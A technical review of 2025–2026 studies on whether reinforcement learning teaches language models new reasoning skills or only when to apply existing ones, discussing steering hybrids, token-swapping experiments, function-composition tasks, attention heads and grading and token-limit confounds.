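The thinking model's reliability as a guide may also differ between the two groups, because in a hybrid it processes text that the base model wrote. For an RL-trained model, that text is fairly similar to its training text. A distilled model was trained on R1's long, hesitant style, so its activations may be less informative when it processes a terse numbered solution. The October version's selection among candidates was meant to keep the text close to what the thinking model was trained on, and the 2026 hybrid has no replacement for that step. A simple check would be to have each thinking model continue from halfway through a hybrid's solution and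 measure how often it reaches the right answer.

### The base model's prompt

The bare prompt used in 2026 matters most on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-32B's base score fell from 92.6% in October to about 69.5%. That 23.1-point drop is about 83% of the 2026 gap between this base model and its RL-trained counterpart.

Going back to the old prompt might improve accuracy on GSM8K about as much as using vectors, categories and a second model. (The 32B hybrid recovered about 77% on average over GSM8K and MATH500.) With the old prompt, which requested step-by-step work, the base model solved more than nine problems in ten, choosing and timing the steps without a thinking model.

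That supports the claim that the base model can reason about grade-school problems, but it weakens the claim that the model can't tell when to do so. On this test, the bare prompt seems to have suppressed an ability that the base model could already use on its own, and the vectors restored it.

The change in grading makes the size of this effect uncertain. Nasvytis, whose ten-question pilot was only a first stage, also ran the October experiment on 500 GSM8K questions with the smallest distilled pair. The October paper doesn't specify how it graded answers, and the default in its code is to have GPT-4.1 compare each answer with the reference solution. Nasvytis couldn't afford that and used two programs that search the text for a final number, the original one and a more tolerant version:

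| | October paper | Original program | Tolerant program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 83.8% | 66.4% | 78.4% |
| Hybrid | 80.8% | 51.8% | 59.4% |
| Thinking | 80.8% | 63.4% | 70.2% |

The answers in the last two columns are the same, so the grading program alone changed the scores by 7 to 12 points. The base model's score changed the most, so the choice of grader can affect the gap between models as well as the overall level. Nasvytis did not reproduce the October numbers. His hybrid scored 15 to 19 points below its base model, whereas the paper had reported a 3-point loss. He lists the grading, the hardware and possible bugs in his own implementation as explanations.

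The base score of Qwen2.5-32B on MATH500 hardly depended on the prompt, so this objection does not apply to the matched comparison. For the other RL pairs, a useful baseline would be each base model with the prompt that Hu and colleagues used in training. Their template describes an assistant that reasons first and then gives the answer in a marked place. They found that even the untrained base model usually followed this format. Comparing the hybrid with that baseline would show what steering adds beyond a suitable prompt.

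### Thinking scores and the token limit

The gap also depends on the thinking model's score, and some of the 2026 scores are surprisingly high given the stated limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. That limit is short for models distilled from R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on a set of competition problems, though those were harder than most of MATH500.

On MATH500, the distilled Qwen-1.5B scored 93.4% in the 2026 study. Its developers reported 83.9%, and the October hybrid study measured 78.6%. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports about 77% for the same model with a limit of 8,192 tokens, four times as long. The distilled Qwen-32B's implied score of 97.5% is also above its published 94.3%.

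The distilled Llama-8B scored 94.0% in 2026. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports 40.2% for the same model at exactly 2,048 tokens. Only 61% of the answers reached a final result within that limit. Even if all of those had been correct, the model would have needed to get about 85% of the unfinished ones right to reach 94%.

The 40.2% probably understates what the model can do. The same setup gave 63.8% on GSM8K with a 1,024-token limit, even though only 1.4% of those answers needed a further prompt for a result. The October study reported 83.4% for this model on GSM8K, so strict answer extraction or some other feature of this setup must have lowered the score by many points. The share of unfinished answers is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on whether a grader accepts them.

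Perhaps the thinking models were allowed longer outputs than the stated limit, or the judge accepted answers that appeared in unfinished reasoning. Either would raise the denominator for the distilled pairs, because their answers are long. The effect is modest, though. For the distilled Qwen-32B, using the published score instead raises recovery from 14.8% to 16%.

A token limit could distort the results more if it applied to the hybrids. A base model steered toward R1's style may start to hesitate and recheck, then run out of tokens before it gives an answer. This would count as a failure to reason, even though the model was only slow. In October, the hybrid guided by the distilled Qwen-32B averaged 784 tokens on MATH500, so most of its answers would have fit. The 2026 hybrid steers differently, so judging the limit's effect on it requires knowing what share of its answers stopped at the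 limit.

The limit definitely applied to the training text, since the vectors for the distilled models were trained on traces of at most 2,048 tokens. If a third or more of a model's solutions to competition problems are unfinished at that point, the training text contains many first attempts but few of the late checks and conclusions that turn a long trace into a correct answer. Retraining the vectors on complete traces would show whether some of the supposedly new skills were only missing because the traces had been cut off.

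## 2025 and 2026: other tests of whether training teaches skills or timing

Several groups have tested the same claim without steering the base model, so their results don't depend on the quality of the steering vectors. They compared base and RL-trained models token by token, taught a model artificial skills to see whether it would learn to combine them through RL, and looked for attention heads that become important during training.

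### Swapping tokens between two models

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, measured where RL changes a model's predictions. They took answers written by RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B and had both the base model and the RL-trained one predict every token. They compared the two sets of probabilities, p and q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

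Here KL(p ‖ m) is the average of log(p/m), weighted by p. The divergence is 0 for identical predictions and log 2, about 0.69, for predictions with no possible tokens in common. Suppose the only possible next tokens are "So" and "However". If RL raises the probability of "However" from 40% to 50%, the divergence is 0.005, compared with 0.086 for an increase from 40% to 80%.

On AIME 2024, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of tokens for a model trained with an RL method called DAPO, and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, whose training kept it closer to the base model.

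Meng and colleagues then let one model write and took the next token from the other wherever the divergence passed a threshold, between 0.03 and 0.08 in these runs. The counts leave out swaps where the token stayed the same:

| RL-trained model | Swap | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | its tokens into base text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
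| SimpleRL | base tokens into its text | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | its tokens into base text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | base tokens into its text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

This is close to the token-insertion control missing from the 2026 hybrid, though with other RL-trained models. As with greedy token insertion, most of the recovery follows from the design. These models sample their tokens, so the mixed text doesn't have to match the RL-trained model's word for word, but an appendix to the paper shows how close it must stay:

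KL(mixed text ‖ RL-trained model's text) = (average KL at untouched tokens) × (expected number of untouched tokens)

With 950 untouched tokens and an average of 0.0001, the total is 0.095. By Pinsker's inequality, the mixed text's accuracy can then differ from the RL-trained model's by at most √(0.095/2), or about 22 percentage points. The calculation makes no assumption about the base model's ability to reason. The same argument applies in reverse when base tokens go into the RL-trained model's text.

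A variant with a limited number of swaps is more informative. After the first k swaps, the base model finishes the answer without help, including at later points where the two models disagree. Even the first few tokens from the RL-trained model raised accuracy, and more tokens raised it further without any sudden jump. So the base model can make use of a better start. (The smooth curve doesn't show that every swap helps a little, because averaging would also smooth out a sudden jump that came at a different point in each problem.)

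The kinds of token that differ give some support to the "when" account. Meng and colleagues found that the tokens at high-divergence positions were mostly function words, reasoning terms and some fragments of equations, while those at low-divergence positions were mostly numerals and operators. In the 2026 hybrid, however, calculation categories made up about half of the steered positions in the 32B RL-trained pair.

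However, many of the swapped tokens look interchangeable to a human reader. Meng and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning is sensitive to small differences in wording. If they are right, part of what RL teaches is a preference for phrasings that happen to lead this particular model to good answers, which is hard to describe as knowing when to check or replan. Swapping one token at a time would show whether the harmless-looking swaps contribute to the collapse or a few important ones account for it.

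RL also seldom moves a token to the top rank if the base model gave it a low probability. At the high-divergence positions, the RL-trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. With DAPO, only about 5% of these top-ranked tokens had a probability below 1% in the base model.

Fine-tuning the same base model on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed its predictions at many more positions than RL did, and more often promoted unlikely tokens. This directly supports the premise of the previous section's simpler explanation, that distillation moves a model further from its base than RL does. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of data and training steps, fine-tuning changed the weights of Qwen2.5-32B about 2.4 times as much as RL did.

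An earlier method, *Nudging* (2024), divided the work differently by using the base model's own certainty to determine when it needed help. When that certainty fell below a threshold, a small model trained to follow instructions supplied the words, which made up about 10% of the tokens. The aim was to make base models follow instructions, so the result provides little evidence about long reasoning, but it shows that a base model's uncertainty can be a useful timing signal.

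### Teaching a model to combine functions

With an ordinary benchmark, nobody knows which skills the base model learned in pretraining. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string and gave them meaningless names, such as func_16, which removes adjacent repeated letters, so "book" becomes "bok". Another function doubles every letter. Applying func_16 and then the doubling function to "book" gives "bbookk", while the opposite order gives "bok", so a model has to apply the functions in the right order.

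The training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved problems with a single function while the definition was in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct answers, removed the definitions and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it had to memorize what each function does. In the second stage, the model saw only function names. It trained either on single functions or on pairs, and the test used functions that had not appeared in this stage:

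| Second stage | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct answers to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs also raised accuracy on problems with four functions from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two. On problems with three functions, more than half of the earlier model's failures came from ignoring the composition, for example by applying one function and stopping. After RL on pairs, this error disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes within a single function.

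Yuan and colleagues also address a common argument that RL adds no new ability. The argument is based on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. On many benchmarks, the base model catches up with the RL-trained model as k grows, which suggests that it could already find the answers and RL only made them more frequent. Yuan and colleagues saw the same pattern on problems with one or two functions. With five functions, however, the RL-trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024 attempts.

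What the model learned also transferred to the number game Countdown, which was not part of the RL training. A model fine-tuned on the basics of Countdown solved 17% of problems with three numbers. Adding RL on the string functions, including pairs of them, raised this to 35%. A model with the same RL but no training in the basics of Countdown failed completely.

These results depend on an unusual starting point. By the second stage, the model had trained on about 116,000 answers that each apply one function and then stop. It may have learned from them to ignore everything else, in which case RL partly removed a habit the first stage had created. Giving the original Llama nested functions with their definitions would show whether it could already combine them.

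The poor result of fine-tuning on pairs counts somewhat against this explanation, because correct answers to pairs should have corrected the habit too. But some of those answers may have been right by luck, since a model that ignores func_16 still gets the right output whenever the string has no repeated letters. Fine-tuning trains the model to copy these lucky answers along with the rest, whereas RL also makes the shortcut less likely when it fails.

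In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found a similar pattern in small models they had pretrained on chains of symbol-rewriting steps. Fine-tuning on successful attempts improved the models early on, then stalled and produced many invalid shortcuts. RL first strengthened the individual steps, then merged several of them into valid larger ones. On a logic-circuit task, RL also enabled Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model, to find short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before RL.

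Other experiments also suggest that training problems have to require combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately through RL nearly always failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that RL on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. The benefit extends beyond artificial strings. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained ordinary training problems in pairs, so that the answer to one feeds into the next. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on test chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4B model and from 58% to 78% for a 30B model.

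Researchers agree less on whether RL can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL helped a model with chains of three to five algebra problems only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Without those, RL had no effect, even though the model could solve the problems individually. The authors note the tension with Yuan's result. The results may differ because Yuan's RL began with pairs, while theirs began with long chains, which a model may never solve and so never be rewarded for.

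RL also seems to have limits when a task requires more than combining known skills. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects in boxes. After RL, it solved 60% to 70% of tests that combined features it had seen only separately, such as a moving box with gravity, up from almost none. On tests with a qualitatively different kind of motion, its success rate stayed near zero.

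### New heads and old patterns

If distillation adds new mechanisms and RL mostly coordinates existing ones, their effects inside the model should differ. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for this difference in attention heads. They used gradients, much as attribution patching does, to estimate how much each connection between components contributes to a model's output, and kept the strongest connections for each model. They call a head "emergent" if it appears in the connections kept for the trained model but not in those kept for the base model.

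During SFT on reasoning traces, many heads entered the set and most stayed. During RL with the scoring rule that DeepSeek used, a few heads entered and left as the reward rose and fell, and the final set was small. Park, Jeong and Kang conclude that this kind of RL mainly makes better use of existing pathways, while SFT and distillation add new ones. Their conclusion fits the contrast Venhoff and colleagues drew in 2026.

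The method doesn't support the word "emergent", though. Every head was already in the base model, and training made it important enough to enter the list. The method also compares answers that begin in the reasoning model's style, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with answers in the base model's style, so some of the new heads may have more to do with that style than with solving problems.

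To test what the heads do, Park, Jeong and Kang switched off 5 to 10 at a time in two distilled models:

| Distilled model | Heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | none | 30.0% | 26.6% | 18.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen-1.5B | emergent | 26.6% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen-1.5B | base model's only | 30.0% | 23.3% | 12.1% | 53.0% |
| Qwen-7B | none | 40.0% | 43.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
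| Qwen-7B | emergent | 53.3% | 46.6% | 35.8% | 78.3% |
| Qwen-7B | base model's only | 53.3% | 43.3% | 37.3% | 83.1% |

In the smaller model, removing the emergent heads lowered scores on all four tests, but removing heads found only in the base model's set lowered two of those scores more. In the larger model, three of four scores rose without the emergent heads, though the rise from 40.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2024 is only four problems. The table offers little evidence that the emergent heads carry a new reasoning skill.

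The same goes for the heads found after RL on grade-school problems. Strengthening them in the base model raised its score on MATH from 56% to 60%, and halving their strength instead raised it to 63%. In a small Llama model, RL also activated many more heads, spread across the early and middle layers, much as SFT had. Park, Jeong and Kang suggest that the weaker Llama model needed broader improvement. If so, what RL does depends on how much the base model can already do, and the contrast between RL and distillation may be less general than the Qwen results imply.

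Baek and Tegmark could steer their distilled models toward overthinking or toward short, incisive answers with feature directions specific to those models. Both are ways of using reasoning, so even a new direction need not correspond to a new kind of reasoning step.

*Echo Chamber* (2025) tested RL on models pretrained from scratch, so it could control the pretraining data, unlike work on Qwen or Llama. The models had 150 million and 1 billion parameters and were pretrained on known mixtures of mathematical text and question-answer datasets. RL amplified one pattern from the mixture and suppressed the others. RL on grade-school problems also improved performance on the harder MATH problems.

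This adds a possibility that neither "when" nor "how" describes well. Suppose a base model solves problems in three styles:

| Style | How often the base model uses it | Accuracy in that style |
|---|---|---|
| short answer | 60% | 20% |
| worked solution | 30% | 50% |
| program code | 10% | 10% |

The model's overall accuracy is 28%. If RL makes it write worked solutions every time, accuracy rises to 50%, although no step has improved. The model makes the same choice at the start of every problem and hasn't learned to time anything within a solution. A single vector that favors the right opening word could produce the whole gain.

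### One change, two descriptions

Yuan's model already knew what every function does before RL on pairs, and afterwards it applied them in the right order. Yuan and colleagues call this a new skill, because they define one as a combination of existing abilities that solves problems the model couldn't solve before. Venhoff and colleagues would call each function a mechanism and the rule for choosing the next one a heuristic, so in their terms the same model has learned "when" to use its mechanisms. The two groups could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether RL teaches new skills.

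The same thing happens with ordinary mathematics. Take the claim that no square number has the form 4y + 3, where y is a whole number. A natural first attempt is to try values. For y from 0 to 4, the results are 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19, and none of them is a square. But there are infinitely many values, so no amount of checking will complete the proof. It takes a different approach, which is to consider even and odd numbers separately:

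(2k)² = 4k², which leaves remainder 0 when divided by 4

(2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 1, which leaves remainder 1

A number of the form 4y + 3 leaves remainder 3, so it can't be a square.

A base model might be able to test values, expand brackets and compare remainders whenever a prompt asks for one of these, but only keep testing values when left alone with this problem. After training, it might try a few values, stop and split the problem into cases. We could equally describe this change in what it writes after "19 is not a square either" as learning *when* to abandon an approach or as learning *how* to prove that something doesn't exist, a method that a textbook might teach in its own chapter.

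A formula shows where the ambiguity comes from. If c stands for the category of the next step, then

p(next step | text so far) = sum over c of p(c | text so far) × p(next step | c, text so far)

The first factor is the "when" and the second is the "how". The split between them depends on how the categories are defined. With a single category called "reasoning", the first factor is always 1, so training can only change the "how". If every possible step is its own category, the second factor is always 1, so training can only change the "when". Venhoff and colleagues used between 5 and 15 categories. If a category such as "Performing Calculations" covers both expanding brackets and taking remainders, then learning to take remainders more often and expand brackets less often counts as "how". If the two operations had separate categories, the same learning would count as "when".

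Choosing the next step may itself be hard. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can make every move that a grandmaster makes, but may not know when to make it. In Countdown, the steps are additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. Yet Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models learn some arrangements of these steps well before others, and that certain lopsided arrangements stay unreliable even at the same depth. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) adds ten ways of routing results between functions to Yuan's string tasks and treats each as a basic skill. The constant-vector results, however, suggest that the rule for choosing a step may sometimes be as simple as a lower threshold.

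This also explains how a model trained with RL can mostly choose tokens that the base model already ranked highly and still solve problems that the base model almost never solves. Suppose a proof needs ten correct choices in a row, and the base model makes each one correctly 25% of the time. It finds the proof about once in a million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts give it only a 0.1% chance of success. If RL raises the probability of each correct choice to 90%, the model finds the proof in 35% of attempts.

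For a fixed list of steps, researchers could still measure skill and timing separately. They would first give both models the same half-finished solution, tell them which step to take next, and compare how often each carries it out correctly. Then they would remove the instruction and compare which step each model chooses. If the models differed only in the second test, "when, not how" would be accurate for those steps.
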